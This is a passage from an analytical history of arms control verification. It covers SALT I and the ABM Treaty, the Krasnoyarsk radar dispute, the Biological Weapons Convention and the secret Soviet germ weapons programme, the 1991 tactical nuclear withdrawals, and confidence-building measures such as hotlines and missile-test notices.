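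The freeze called for extensive inspection on each country's territory, and Moscow refused. American officials had concerns too. They feared that inspectors checking re-entry vehicles, which carry warheads back through the atmosphere, would learn about American warheads and the devices that helped them penetrate defences. They decided that factory inspections were not in their country's interest, but also that they needed more observation than they had to judge Soviet compliance.

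By the end of the decade, better satellites had made it possible to check some kinds of limit without inspections. Satellites could reliably detect silos and submarines but not missiles, so negotiators limited launchers. In July 1969, according to the State Department, Nixon's administration set up a Verification Panel to work out whether the United States could monitor Soviet activity under any agreement. The United States then dropped its demand for inspections. Coe and Vaynman classify SALT I as a closed deal, in which each side relies on its own intelligence.

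Their comparison has two weaknesses. American satellites had been photographing Soviet missile sites since 1960, so improvements in satellites, rather than their invention, have to explain the change. Coe and Vaynman also acknowledge in a footnote that Moscow had another reason to reject the freeze: it would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States. By 1972 the Soviet Union had more launchers. Satellites explain fairly well how the two countries could do without inspectors, but the Soviet build-up is probably the larger reason Moscow had become willing to stop.

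### What the limits held back

The limits on defences held. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow and did not build a second. Nixon's original plan, Safeguard, was for twelve American sites, but the United States finished only one, in North Dakota, and shut it down in 1976.

Congress might have stopped Safeguard even without the treaty. In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on funding for the system's first phase, and Vice President Agnew broke the tie. The best evidence that the treaty restrained the United States is that Washington eventually withdrew to build defences the treaty prohibited. It is harder to say what the Soviet Union would have built without the treaty.

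The same uncertainty affects the freeze on launchers. *Special SALT BriefNotes* (1972), apparently an American government briefing, claimed that the Soviet Union was producing eight or nine missile submarines a year and could have 80 to 85 within five years, compared with the 62 the agreement allowed. The briefing conceded that the Soviets might not have meant to build more ICBMs, but said that building more in the next five years would now break the agreement. It was written to explain a deal the administration had just made, and its submarine projection assumed that Soviet shipyards would keep up their pace.

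Soviet records suggest that the ICBM force was already levelling off. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) uses the papers of a Soviet defence official to count the missiles year by year. The Soviet Union had 1,254 ICBMs in 1970 and 1,293 in 1972, not counting the oldest types. After a long argument over strategy, its leaders had also decided to concentrate on missiles with several warheads in stronger silos. The cap may therefore have stopped an increase that Moscow no longer wanted very much. It required almost no sacrifice from the United States, which had no plans for more launchers in the near future.

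Neither country showed restraint in the number of warheads. The next table gives American figures from Historical Statistics of the United States.

| American warheads | 1970 | 1972 | 1977 |
|---|---|---|---|
| On ICBMs | 1,306 | 1,726 | 2,251 |
| On submarine missiles | 1,630 | 3,276 | 5,477 |
| Total on missiles | 2,936 | 5,002 | 7,728 |

During the five years of the Interim Agreement, the United States added more than 2,700 missile warheads without adding a launcher. In 1972 each of the 1,293 Soviet missiles in Podvig's count carried a single warhead. The Soviet Union followed the United States in 1974, when it deployed its first MIRVed missile, and by 1978–79 it had almost 500 of them, carrying more than 3,000 warheads. Defense Department figures collected in Norris and Cochran's *US-USSR/Russian Strategic Offensive Nuclear Forces* (1997) put all Soviet strategic warheads at 5,000 in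 January 1979 and 7,000 two years later. Norris and Cochran think the department's public totals were too low for both countries.

MIRVs also reduced the number of missiles needed to attack an opponent's silos. To be fairly sure of destroying a silo, an attacker would aim two warheads at it. Attacking the 1,054 American silos with single-warhead missiles would take about 2,100 missiles, more than the Soviet Union had. With ten warheads on each missile, it would take only about 210, the figure Americans commonly quoted in the late 1970s. An agreement that capped launchers but not warheads therefore allowed the advantage of striking first to grow, at least on paper.

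Thomas Schelling made a similar complaint in 1985. *What History Can Teach* (Cameron, 2020) reports that he admired the agreements of 1972 but thought arms control had since "gone off the tracks". Negotiators argued about numbers while the superpowers competed in accuracy, speed and warheads per target. This was partly because satellites could count launchers, but also because the United States led in MIRVs and was not eager to give up that lead. Monitoring flight tests could show which types of missile carried MIRVs, and the SALT II treaty of 1979 used this to set moderate limits on them.

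### What planners could and could not forecast

The number of Soviet launchers was highly predictable. From 1976 to 1990, the total in Podvig's table stayed between 1,397 and 1,416. The Interim Agreement expired in 1977, but both governments said they would keep to its limits while they negotiated a successor. According to Podvig, American intelligence knew the size of the Soviet force well throughout this period. Forecasts made in the 1960s, when the United States had satellites but no agreement capped launchers, were much less accurate.

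Forecasts of warhead numbers were much less accurate. According to a 1973 paper in the files of NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, it was too early to assess the latest test of a Soviet missile with three warheads. Within a few years, some American projections were as high as 14,000 deployed Soviet ICBM warheads by the mid-1980s. The total for 1985, calculated from Podvig's table, was about 6,100 warheads that could be aimed separately.

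American analysts also thought Soviet missiles were more accurate than they were. They estimated that half the warheads from the missiles tested in the late 1970s would land within 220 to 280 metres of their targets. According to Soviet test results, the distance was 350 to 400 metres, a difference that matters a great deal when the target is a hardened silo. In 1978 American intelligence projected that only about 17 of 1,000 silo-based American missiles would survive a Soviet attack ten years later. Podvig calculates that in 1991 the Soviet Union barely reached the capability Americans had credited it with a decade earlier.

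Fear of this "window of vulnerability" helped persuade the United States to build new missiles, the MX and the Trident II, and later to begin the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence. Moscow's denial that it was seeking a first strike had almost no effect on the American debate. Planners assumed the worst about warheads and accuracy, which were neither firmly limited nor easy to observe, but not about launchers, which were limited and clearly visible to satellites. This contrast does not show how much the limit and the satellites each contributed, because both applied to launchers. But forecasts were poorer in the 1960s, when the United States had satellites and no limit, which suggests that the limit added something satellites alone did not.

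### An agreement that both sides hoped to win

Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* documents that some of the Americans who shaped the ABM Treaty wanted an advantage over the Soviet Union. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird and his deputy, David Packard, believed that American electronics and computing would eventually produce a far better missile defense than the Soviets could build. They accepted tight limits in late 1969 only because Congress seemed unwilling to pay for more than two ABM sites. A treaty would hold the Soviet Union to the level Congress had imposed on the United States.

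When senators became more generous in 1970, Laird and Packard regretted the offer. In 1971 the Pentagon called for a treaty that allowed the United States four sites for every Soviet one. It later proposed placing thousands of small interceptors around American silos, while the Soviet Union could still defend only Moscow. Nixon and Kissinger concluded that the Soviets would accept only equal limits, but the Pentagon still influenced the final text. The State Department and the disarmament agency had favoured a complete ban, partly because a ban that also covered testing would have been easier to verify. The treaty instead allowed some testing, did not restrict research on new technologies, and let either party withdraw on six months' notice if it decided that extraordinary events had jeopardized its "supreme interests". The Soviet negotiators had thought a withdrawal clause unnecessary.

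Kissinger wanted both stability and advantage. He told Nixon in 1969 that an agreement could preserve "'equality' at worst and a U.S. edge at best". Maurer argues that the treaty succeeded because it gave those who wanted stability firm restrictions immediately and those who wanted an advantage the chance to build later.

The treaty could still have made the two countries safer, because a limit of 100 interceptors lets the other side's planners stop preparing for 1,000, whatever the negotiators secretly hoped. Cameron sees a broader overlap in the two sides' interests, arguing that Washington and Moscow both used arms control to contain threats to the order they dominated, including the spread of nuclear weapons and growing restlessness among their allies. The United States kept improving its weapons partly to reassure allies that it would still defend them, so that they had less reason to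 acquire nuclear weapons themselves. The American search for an advantage could therefore help sustain the arrangement, although it also fed the technological competition that worried Schelling.

Seeking an advantage did not always work. The United States left MIRVs unlimited when it was the only country that had them. But Soviet missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, and by the end of the 1970s the Soviet Union had more ICBM warheads than the United States.

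### The radar at Krasnoyarsk

An observation is easier to act on when both sides have agreed beforehand on what it means. In 1972 the American delegation wanted a common definition of a "heavy" missile, because the agreement barred the Soviet Union from putting heavy missiles in silos built for light ones. The Soviet delegation refused, so the Americans announced their own definition. The Soviet Union then filled many of its old silos with the UR-100N, a considerably larger missile with six warheads. American critics called this bad faith, but Moscow had never accepted the American definition and could say it had not violated the agreement.

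The two governments had agreed on a clearer rule for radars. Both needed large ones to warn of an attack, but a radar deep inside a country could also guide interceptors defending the territory around it. Article VI of the ABM Treaty therefore allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward.

In 1983 American satellites discovered a huge radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, in Siberia. It was hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and faced north-east across Soviet territory. The ABM Treaty restricted where such radars could be built and which way they could face, so satellite images were enough to allege a violation. Without the treaty, analysts would have had to guess what the radar was for. The Reagan administration took the matter to the Standing Consultative Commission and publicly accused Moscow of a violation.

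Moscow replied that the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty permitted, so the rule had narrowed the argument about purpose but not ended it. Moscow also complained about American radars in Greenland and Britain. The Commission had no power to settle the dispute, which lasted for years. In 1987 the Soviet government let a group of American congressmen visit the site. In October 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar violated the treaty, and the Soviet Union dismantled it before it ever operated.

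Gorbachev's desire for better relations probably contributed more to this than the Commission did. But the rule gave American officials a precise demand to make, and they could check by satellite whether Moscow had met it. Satellites also detected the violation long before it could have become part of a nationwide defence, so verification was adequate in the Cambridge scholars' sense.

### The American withdrawal

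By the late 1990s many of the Americans who had wanted an advantage in missile defence thought the technology was ready. They also worried about small missile forces in countries such as North Korea, which had not signed the treaty. President Clinton tried to negotiate changes that would permit a wider American defence, but Russia refused. According to the Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*, President George W. Bush gave notice on 13 December 2001, and the United States left the treaty on 13 June 2002.

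The United States withdrew from the ABM Treaty because it no longer wanted the limit. It had not accused Russia of cheating, and verification had not broken down. After 2002, Russian satellites could still photograph American interceptors, but no treaty capped the number of interceptors. The day after the withdrawal took effect, Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, the 1993 agreement that would have eliminated MIRVs on land-based missiles.

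## Limits without inspection, in germ weapons and in the 1991 nuclear withdrawals

In April 1972, a month before they signed SALT I, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which banned weapons that satellites could not count. The convention provided for no inspections, and Soviet leaders soon began a large secret expansion of their germ weapons programme. In 1991 and 1992, American, Soviet and Russian presidents promised to withdraw or destroy thousands of short-range nuclear weapons. These promises did not provide for inspections either, but both countries mostly kept them.

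### A ban that depends on purpose

States that join the convention promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire germs or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for protective or other peaceful purposes. They also give up weapons and equipment designed to spread them for hostile purposes. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already banned using germs in war, though many states reserved the right to retaliate in kind. The convention took effect in March 1975, and members then had nine months to destroy their stocks or convert them to peaceful use.

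The same flask of anthrax can therefore be legal or illegal, depending on what its owner means to do with it. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine. A tonne would be hard to explain, but a state does not need to keep that much, because it can grow more from a small sample within weeks. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, consider military biotechnology hard to tell from civilian, partly because some dangerous agents are microscopic and also have peaceful uses.

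Inspectors would have had trouble with this, and Moscow was no more willing to admit them than it had been during the test ban talks. Britain first proposed a separate treaty on germ weapons in 1968 and wanted United Nations experts to investigate complaints that a state had used them, but the final text left this out. A member that suspects cheating can only consult the others or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

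American officials accepted these terms because they thought they risked little. President Nixon had given up germ weapons in November 1969, before any treaty existed. His advisers considered them slow and dependent on the weather, and the United States could answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. They also saw that germs might give poor countries a cheap way to kill on a large scale, so the United States would gain if everybody gave them up. This position was reasonable by the Cambridge scholars' standard of adequate verification, since American officials doubted that a Soviet germ weapon would matter militarily. They did not foresee genetic engineering, which scientists first demonstrated in 1973.

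### The Soviet programme

The Soviet army had worked on germ weapons since the 1920s. After signing the convention, Soviet leaders created Biopreparat, an organization that officially made vaccines and medicines but secretly developed weapons for the military. The biologist Yuri Ovchinnikov had helped persuade them that the new genetics could produce better weapons, and that military money would help Soviet biology catch up with the West. Biopreparat's scientists worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, among other diseases, and tried to make bacteria that antibiotics could not kill.

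Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that more than 60,000 people worked in the whole programme at its peak. He also said that a plant at Stepnogorsk, Kazakhstan, could have made about 300 tonnes of anthrax in ten months if the country had mobilized for war. Specialists have questioned some of Alibek's claims, and no outsider has checked the total. But other defectors, Western visitors and eventually the Russian government confirmed that the programme was large and illegal.

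Alibek also said that he and his colleagues had believed the Americans were cheating. Nixon had announced the end of the American programme, but no Soviet inspector had checked. In December 1991 Alibek toured several American sites and was convinced that the Americans had stopped. If Soviet leaders had been playing a stag hunt, such a visit in 1973 might have changed their minds. But Ovchinnikov's argument gave them reasons to want the weapons whatever the Americans did, which suggests they were not playing one. Alibek's beliefs are also weak evidence of what the Politburo believed.

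### Sverdlovsk and the American accusations

In April 1979 anthrax killed at least 66 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, but American intelligence analysts suspected a leak from a military laboratory in the city. In March 1980 the US government asked the Soviet government to explain. Western scientists disagreed about the cause. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who had urged Nixon to give up germ weapons, thought the Soviet explanation plausible.

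He changed his mind after the Soviet Union collapsed and he could go there with a team. They mapped where the victims had been on Monday 2 April and found most of them in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. Sheep and cows had died further along the same line. The team estimated that the leak might have been less than a gram of spores, which suggests how little physical evidence a violation can leave.

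In 1981 the Reagan administration also accused the Soviet Union of supplying its allies in Laos and Cambodia with toxins made from fungi, which refugees described as a "yellow rain". But Meselson and others found that the yellow spots were largely bee droppings, and other laboratories mostly failed to find the toxins. American officials were right about Sverdlovsk and probably wrong about yellow rain, but at the time people outside government had no good way to tell which charge was stronger.

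The convention's members tried to improve matters in 1986 by agreeing to exchange yearly declarations about their high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks. Nobody could check the declarations, so a state that was already cheating could submit false ones. The Soviet Union left its weapons work out of its declarations.

The decisive information came from a defector, Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad. He fled to Britain in 1989 and described the programme from the inside. The British and American governments complained to Gorbachev in private, and in January 1991 experts from both countries visited four of the sites. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that they had seen a weapons programme. Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted in 1992, as president of Russia, that the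 programme existed and that military work had caused the deaths. In April of that year he ordered the programme to stop.

Western governments could not confirm that Russia had ended its offensive germ weapons programme. In September 1992 Russia agreed to exchange visits with Britain and the United States, but it never opened its main military laboratories, and the visits soon ended. The State Department has said in recent years that Russia still has an offensive programme, which Russia denies.

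### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

In 1995 the convention's members began negotiating a protocol that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat and would put the secrets of their biodefence programme and drug companies at risk. The transparency–security trade-off was unusually bad here, because the inspections would have revealed a good deal while detecting little.

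That September the *New York Times* reported that American agencies had built a copy of a Soviet germ bomblet and a small germ factory made from parts bought on the open market. The government said this was defensive research, which the convention allows, but some arms control lawyers were not sure the projects qualified. A foreign inspector would have found it hard to tell whether either project was defensive, and Washington had good reason not to want inspectors there.

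The members returned to verification only in 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the convention. Its mandate includes "possible legally-binding measures" (United Nations, 2026). According to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), a series of reports by the analyst Richard Guthrie, delegates had provisionally agreed on 93.5 percent of the group's draft report by the end of August 2026. But they are still far from inspections, because the part on verification largely concerns what another working group would discuss. Even in that part, the United States has questioned the phrase "legally-binding", and India wants any arrangement to apply equally to everyone.

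The group works by consensus, so one country can block the report, and Iran and Russia have both raised objections. The Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 review conference warned in August that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The group has five working days left, from 7 to 11 December, before the next review conference in 2027, and the one after that is not due until 2032.

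### What the ban achieved

CBW Events credits the convention with a major part in keeping germ weapons from spreading as widely as many people had feared. No government now admits to having them, whereas nuclear powers often boast of theirs. Even the Soviet Union went to great trouble to hide its programme, which shows that the ban had some force, because a state cannot frighten its rivals with a weapon it cannot mention. But germ weapons also have the military drawbacks that Nixon's advisers saw, and these alone would have put many governments off. And nobody can be sure how many programmes there have been. South Africa, a member of the convention, ran a small secret one in the 1980s, and Iraq had already signed when it started its own.

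The best evidence that the ban restrained someone is American conduct in the 1980s. Nixon had closed the American germ weapons programme before the convention was agreed. American officials later became convinced that Moscow was cheating, but they spent more on defences against germs and did not restart the programme. No treaty yet forbade the United States to make chemical weapons, and in 1987 it resumed producing them after a break of 18 years. The comparison is imperfect because American soldiers thought gas more useful than germs, but the convention probably helped to keep the germ programme closed even after the Soviet Union had violated the ban.

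### The withdrawals of 1991

Tactical nuclear weapons are meant for use on the battlefield or at sea, and include artillery shells, short-range missiles, depth charges and bombs for smaller aircraft. No treaty has limited the number of warheads for them. By 1991 both superpowers had thousands. On 27 September President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would destroy or withdraw most of its tactical weapons, and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev replied eight days later with promises of his own, which Yeltsin renewed and added to after the Soviet Union broke up. These statements are known as the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

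| Weapons | Bush, September 1991 | Gorbachev, October 1991 | Yeltsin, January 1992 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artillery shells and short-range missile warheads | Destroy all | Destroy all | Stop making them |
| Weapons on surface ships and attack submarines | Remove all, destroying some and storing the rest | The same | Destroy a third |
| Aircraft bombs | Cut by about two-thirds | Put in storage if Washington did too | Destroy half |
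| Warheads for shooting down aircraft | No pledge | Withdraw, and destroy some | Destroy half |

Both presidents were in a hurry because hardliners in Moscow had tried to overthrow Gorbachev in August 1991, and the Soviet republics were breaking away with nuclear weapons still on their soil. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives, 1991-1992* recounts that an Azerbaijani nationalist movement had already tried to seize some. A treaty would have taken years to negotiate and ratify. Gorbachev proposed talks on a binding, verifiable treaty as part of his reply, but Washington was not ready for them, and the Soviet Union dissolved within three months.

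Neither government gave up much that it still wanted. With the Soviet army leaving central Europe, the United States had little use for short-range weapons in Germany, where the public disliked them. The American Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to go further than Bush and destroy every tactical weapon at sea, but civilian officials in the Pentagon insisted on keeping some cruise missile warheads in storage. The warheads stayed there until the Obama administration decided in 2010 to retire them. Gorbachev was short of money and needed to show that he had influence in Washington.

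Sokov and Potter estimate that the two countries cut at least 25,000 tactical weapons and have dismantled most of them, a deeper reduction than any treaty has achieved. Russia says it has cut its stockpile by 75 percent, but Moscow has never published a starting figure, so converting that percentage into a number of weapons requires an outside estimate. An unofficial estimate that Sokov and Potter consider authoritative puts the Soviet stockpile at almost 22,000 in 1991. A 75 percent cut would leave roughly 5,000 by the early 2000s, including retired weapons awaiting dismantlement. Independent estimates of the number ready for use at that time were about 2,000.

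Some of the withdrawals were visible. South Korea's president announced in December 1991 that there were no nuclear weapons in his country. By mid-1992 the Soviet tactical weapons had left Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, and the new governments there knew they had gone. But once the warheads were inside Russia, outsiders could no longer track them.

Later attempts to repeat the method went less well. In 2001 President George W. Bush suggested cutting long-range weapons without a formal agreement, but Putin wanted a treaty, and the two countries agreed on a very short one. In 2013 President Obama proposed that he and Putin simply declare a limit a third lower than New START's. Moscow would not discuss it unless the talks also covered missile defence and long-range conventional weapons. Sokov and Potter thought Russia generally distrusted informal promises, although in 2025 Russia itself offered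 to keep informally to New START's limits for a year after the treaty expired.

### Why the nuclear promises held better

The repeated prisoner's dilemma helps explain the difference. In that game, a year of cheating gained a state 1, and getting caught lost it 18 in discounted future benefits. If the gain is *g* instead of 1, a detection rate of *g*/18 is enough to deter cheating. If *g* is zero or less, a state will comply even if nobody is watching. If *g* is 3, its rival must catch one attempt in six. If *g* is 3 but a state that is caught loses only 2, because its rival does little in response, even certain detection will not deter cheating.

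For most of the weapons in the 1991 promises, *g* was probably close to zero or below it. An old nuclear artillery shell was expensive to guard and a danger to its owner if the country fell apart, and a few hundred hidden shells would have made little difference to a state that kept thousands of long-range warheads. Soviet leaders in the 1970s, by contrast, expected cheating on the germ weapons ban to give them a kind of weapon that the United States had given up, and the United States had little chance of finding out. They also had little to fear if it did, because the obvious punishment was for the United States to bring back its own germ weapons, which it did not want to do. Washington's confidence that it could do without these weapons had also made the ban easy to sign.

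This explanation makes the withdrawals look less impressive as arms control, because if both governments wanted to be rid of the weapons, they might have scrapped them anyway. Russia's shortage of money and the age of its warheads would have encouraged it to do so. Still, Gorbachev answered within days and matched Bush's list almost item by item, so the exchange at least affected which weapons went and how soon. The promises about ships are better evidence of restraint than the destruction of old shells, because Russia kept some naval warheads and could have put them back to sea. In 2007 the general in charge of nuclear storage said that Russia no longer deployed them on ships or submarines but could do so "if necessary".

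### Counting what nobody inspects

The promises produced much more restraint than predictability for American planners. One reason was that Bush and Gorbachev had not defined their terms. Both spoke of moving weapons to central storage. Washington took this to mean places far from the ships and aircraft that would use them, while Moscow meant any store under the defence ministry's nuclear department, including some at naval bases. A satellite photograph of a guarded bunker beside a Russian harbour could not show whether Moscow had broken its promise, because the two sides disagreed about what it had promised.

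They also exchanged very little information. From 1997 Russia and NATO told each other what percentage of their tactical weapons they had cut, but the exchange ended with the Kosovo war of 1999. Most of the aircraft, ships and missiles that can carry tactical warheads also carry conventional ones, so counting them gives only a rough idea of the number of tactical warheads.

American agencies have said for several years that Russia has between 1,000 and 2,000 tactical warheads, and in March 2026 the US military command responsible for nuclear forces put the figure at "up to 2,000". Private analysts depend partly on these statements. The Federation of American Scientists estimated 1,477 in 2025, a figure that the Congressional Research Service's *Russia's Nuclear Weapons* (2026) still gives. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026*, by the Federation's Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, raised the estimate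 to about 1,794. This does not necessarily mean that Russia built another 317 warheads. The team raised its figure largely because the American military had published a total for the whole Russian stockpile, and it says it does not have much confidence in the new number either. It also warns that official and private estimates can end up repeating each other, and that the American military tends to prefer the higher ones.

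Forecasts of Russia's tactical arsenal have been less accurate. In 2018 American officials said that Russia had been adding tactical weapons for a decade, although the Federation's estimates showed a cut of about a third. In 2020 the nuclear command predicted significant growth over the next ten years, and by 2022 it was rumoured that the number might double by 2030. The State Department reported in 2026 that it saw no sign of a large increase. Planners have so far been wrong to assume the worst, which they also did about Soviet warheads in the 1970s.

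They had some excuse, because Russian officials kept changing their account of the promises. In 1996, when NATO was preparing to expand, the defence minister wrote that Russia might have to increase the tactical weapons near its borders. In October 2004 the foreign ministry said the promises had been a gesture of goodwill and that Russia was no longer bound by them. In 2018 the ministry said the promises "remain fully relevant". Sokov and Potter find that Russia continued the reductions after the 2004 statement and probably fulfilled its promises two or three years later.

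The uncertainty has since become an argument against other agreements. Russia refuses to negotiate limits on its tactical nuclear weapons, which it says make up for NATO's stronger conventional forces. According to Arms Control Today's *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary for arms control, called Russia's lead in these weapons an "intolerable disadvantage" in February 2026 and criticized New START for leaving them out. In Senate testimony the next month, DiNanno (2026) repeated an old warning that the gap between the two arsenals "could undermine predictability and stability". Russia's tactical stockpile is by most estimates less than a tenth of what the Soviet Union had in 1991.

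## Hotlines, notifications and observers, information agreed without limits

In 1991 Bush and Gorbachev promised to withdraw thousands of weapons but agreed on almost no way to show each other what they had done. In other agreements between East and West, governments accepted few or no limits on their forces but agreed to keep a hotline open, announce tests and exercises, or let observers in. Negotiators designed each measure to prevent a particular misunderstanding.

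| Measure | What governments share | The misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Hotline, 1963 | Messages between leaders | An unexplained move in a crisis looks like the start of a war |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Signals, warnings and yearly reviews | A reckless captain or pilot looks like an attacker |
| Stockholm Document, 1986, and Vienna Document, 1990 | Notice of exercises, with observers at large ones | An exercise looks like an invasion, or the reverse |
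| Missile launch agreement, 1988 | Date, launch area and impact area of each test | A test looks like a nuclear strike |
| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | Photographs from unarmed aircraft | Ordinary forces look like a secret build-up |

### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev sometimes took many hours to arrive. The Americans at one point had two contradictory letters from Khrushchev and had to guess what he wanted. That December Washington proposed a direct link. *Nuclear Hotlines* (Miller, 2020) quotes the American paper's warning that "sudden and unexplained changes in the military situation" could increase the risk of war. The two governments signed a *Memorandum of Understanding* (1963) in June, and a teletype line opened on 30 August. According to FAS, the United States wanted to reserve it for emergencies, such as a military crisis moving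 too fast for ordinary diplomacy.

The leaders exchanged twenty messages during the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, when they backed opposite sides. President Johnson used the line to assure Moscow that he too was trying to restrain Israel. On 10 June the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, replied that Johnson's information about a ceasefire in Syria was wrong, and threatened military action unless the fighting stopped within hours. Johnson sent the US Sixth Fleet towards the Syrian coast. The crisis passed, partly because Israel had by then taken the Golan Heights and was ready to stop. Miller concludes that the hotline made matters worse at one critical moment. He also notes that Henry Kissinger sent a hotline message during the India-Pakistan war of 1971 "to keep up the pressure" on Moscow.

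These cases show how narrow the hotline's original job is. A leader can use it to explain a move that the other side has misread, but the explanation helps only if the other side believes it, and under Fearon's theory we would expect a bluffing leader to use the hotline too. The cases don't show that the hotline failed at that job, since Johnson understood Kosygin's threat and Kosygin could have delivered it through an ambassador.

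### Ships and aircraft at close quarters

As the Soviet navy grew in the 1960s, its ships and aircraft began to harass American ones. Soviet crews bumped American ships, shone lights at their bridges and flew mock attacks, and the Americans did some of this too. On 25 May 1968, a Soviet bomber making low passes near the aircraft carrier USS *Essex* crashed into the Norwegian Sea, killing its crew. Alberque, Pomper and colleagues (2026) write in *Mitigating Miscalculation* that the crash came dangerously close to starting a conflict.

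Four years later the two countries signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. It forbids simulated attacks on the other side's ships and aircraft, and requires captains to keep clear of carriers that are launching or recovering aircraft. Ships exchange agreed signals, and each government gives three to five days' warning of anything dangerous it plans to do on the high seas. Officers from both navies meet once a year to go through complaints. The agreement therefore limits conduct, though not weapons, as well as providing for the exchange of information.

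Pedrozo reports in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement* (2012) that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years. He takes the figure from a retired American admiral and doesn't explain what counted as an incident. The naval historian David Winkler writes in *Trust Began with a Lie* (2016) that the number "dropped off substantially" in the first decade. Relations were improving in 1972 for other reasons, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

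The agreement's record when relations got worse is therefore more informative. In April 1980, four months after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States complained of eight incidents involving the USS *Harlan County*, which was watching Soviet exercises in the Barents Sea. Some American officials wanted to postpone that year's review. Winkler (2022) recounts in *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* that a legal adviser replied that the review was the place to complain about violations, and the Americans went to Moscow. In 1983 the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner, and its navy then obstructed the American and Japanese search for the wreck. The United States protested under the agreement, and the harassment stopped. That year the American navy secretary, John Lehman, said that Soviet practices had ended after Americans raised them at reviews,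 and that American pilots had also changed how they approached Soviet bombers.

Neither navy had much to gain from breaking the agreement, because one more near miss was worth little and the two would meet again within days, which made retaliation easy. The Soviet navy also liked being treated as the equal of the American one. Pedrozo, who opposes a similar agreement with China, argues that these conditions are missing there. China and the United States disagree about what foreign warships may do near the Chinese coast, and much of the harassment up to 2009 came from fishing boats, cargo ships and law enforcement vessels, which a navy-to-navy agreement would not cover.

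In 1972 Moscow wanted fixed minimum distances and Washington insisted on general rules of good conduct, a dispute that remains open. In April 2016 two Russian attack aircraft repeatedly flew low over the destroyer USS *Donald Cook* in the Baltic. An article from the U.S. Naval Institute notes that American captains must defend their ships against "demonstrated hostile intent" and raises the question of when a fast, low pass meets that standard. A fixed distance would give captains a clearer answer, though a pilot who wanted to intimidate could still fly right up to the limit.

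### Missile tests

A test missile and a nuclear attack look the same on radar for the first few minutes. A 1971 agreement required the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other of a launch only if the missile would fly beyond the launching country's territory toward the other country. In 1987 the two governments agreed to set up nuclear risk reduction centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed by translators and experts, to pass routine notices. A year later they agreed to announce every test of a long-range missile through these centres at least 24 hours in advance. Each notice gives the planned date, the launch area and the area where the warheads will land, and remains valid for four days.

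A government planning an attack could announce a test as cover, but it would have to name a harmless place for the missile to land. Radar would show within minutes that the missile was heading somewhere else, or that there were far too many missiles for a test. The notice reveals little, since the other side's satellites would detect the launch anyway. Neither government gains by having a test mistaken for an attack, so this is close to a stag hunt, where reassurance is enough for both sides to cooperate. Alberque and colleagues found no reported disruption since 1988, and the two countries still exchange notices.

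The system does not cover every country. In January 1995 Russian officers mistook a Norwegian research rocket for an American missile launched from a submarine. Norway had told Moscow about the launch in advance, but the message had not reached the radar crews. Partly in response, the United States and Russia agreed in 2000 to build a centre in Moscow where 16 Americans and 19 Russians would share early-warning data around the clock. The centre never opened because the governments disagreed about missile defence and could not agree on who would pay taxes and bear liability.

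Alberque and colleagues conclude that modest, clearly defined agreements last while broad and intrusive ones fail. That is true of their cases, but states also find it easy to keep promises that require almost no sacrifice. China considers even launch notices too revealing to accept a formal obligation to give them to the United States, although it notified Washington of a test over the Pacific in 2024.

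### Exercises and overflights

An army on exercise is armed, fuelled and out of its barracks, so it is well placed to invade. The Warsaw Pact held large exercises around Czechoslovakia in 1968 before invading it. In 1975 the 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act agreed to give 21 days' notice of manoeuvres with more than 25,000 troops, but inviting observers was voluntary. The CSCE's *Document of the Stockholm Conference* (1986) made the rules much stricter, and the Vienna Document, first agreed in 1990 and last revised in 2011, lowered the thresholds again.

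| | Helsinki, 1975 | Stockholm, 1986 | Vienna, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice given | 21 days | 42 days | 42 days |
| Troops that require notice | More than 25,000 | 13,000 | 9,000 |
| Tanks that require notice | None set | 300 | 250 |
| Troops that require observers | Voluntary | 17,000 | 13,000 |

States also exchange yearly exercise calendars and may ask to inspect an area. The Vienna Document does include one limit, which allows each state a single exercise with more than 40,000 troops every three years. It also has a large exception, since a government need not give advance notice of a snap exercise that it has not announced to its own troops.

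A hypothetical example shows how notices can give warning. Suppose a country masses troops near its neighbour 51 times, 50 times for exercises and once to invade. Whenever troops gather, the chance of invasion is about 2 percent. Now suppose the country announces 95 percent of its real exercises but would announce an invasion force only 20 percent of the time, because an announcement brings observers. If troops gather with notice, the chance of invasion falls to about 0.4 percent. If they gather without notice, it rises to about 24 percent, so a missing notice is a strong warning. But if the country becomes lax and announces only 20 percent of its real exercises, the chance of invasion when troops gather without notice is again about 2 percent, and a missing notice no longer gives any warning.

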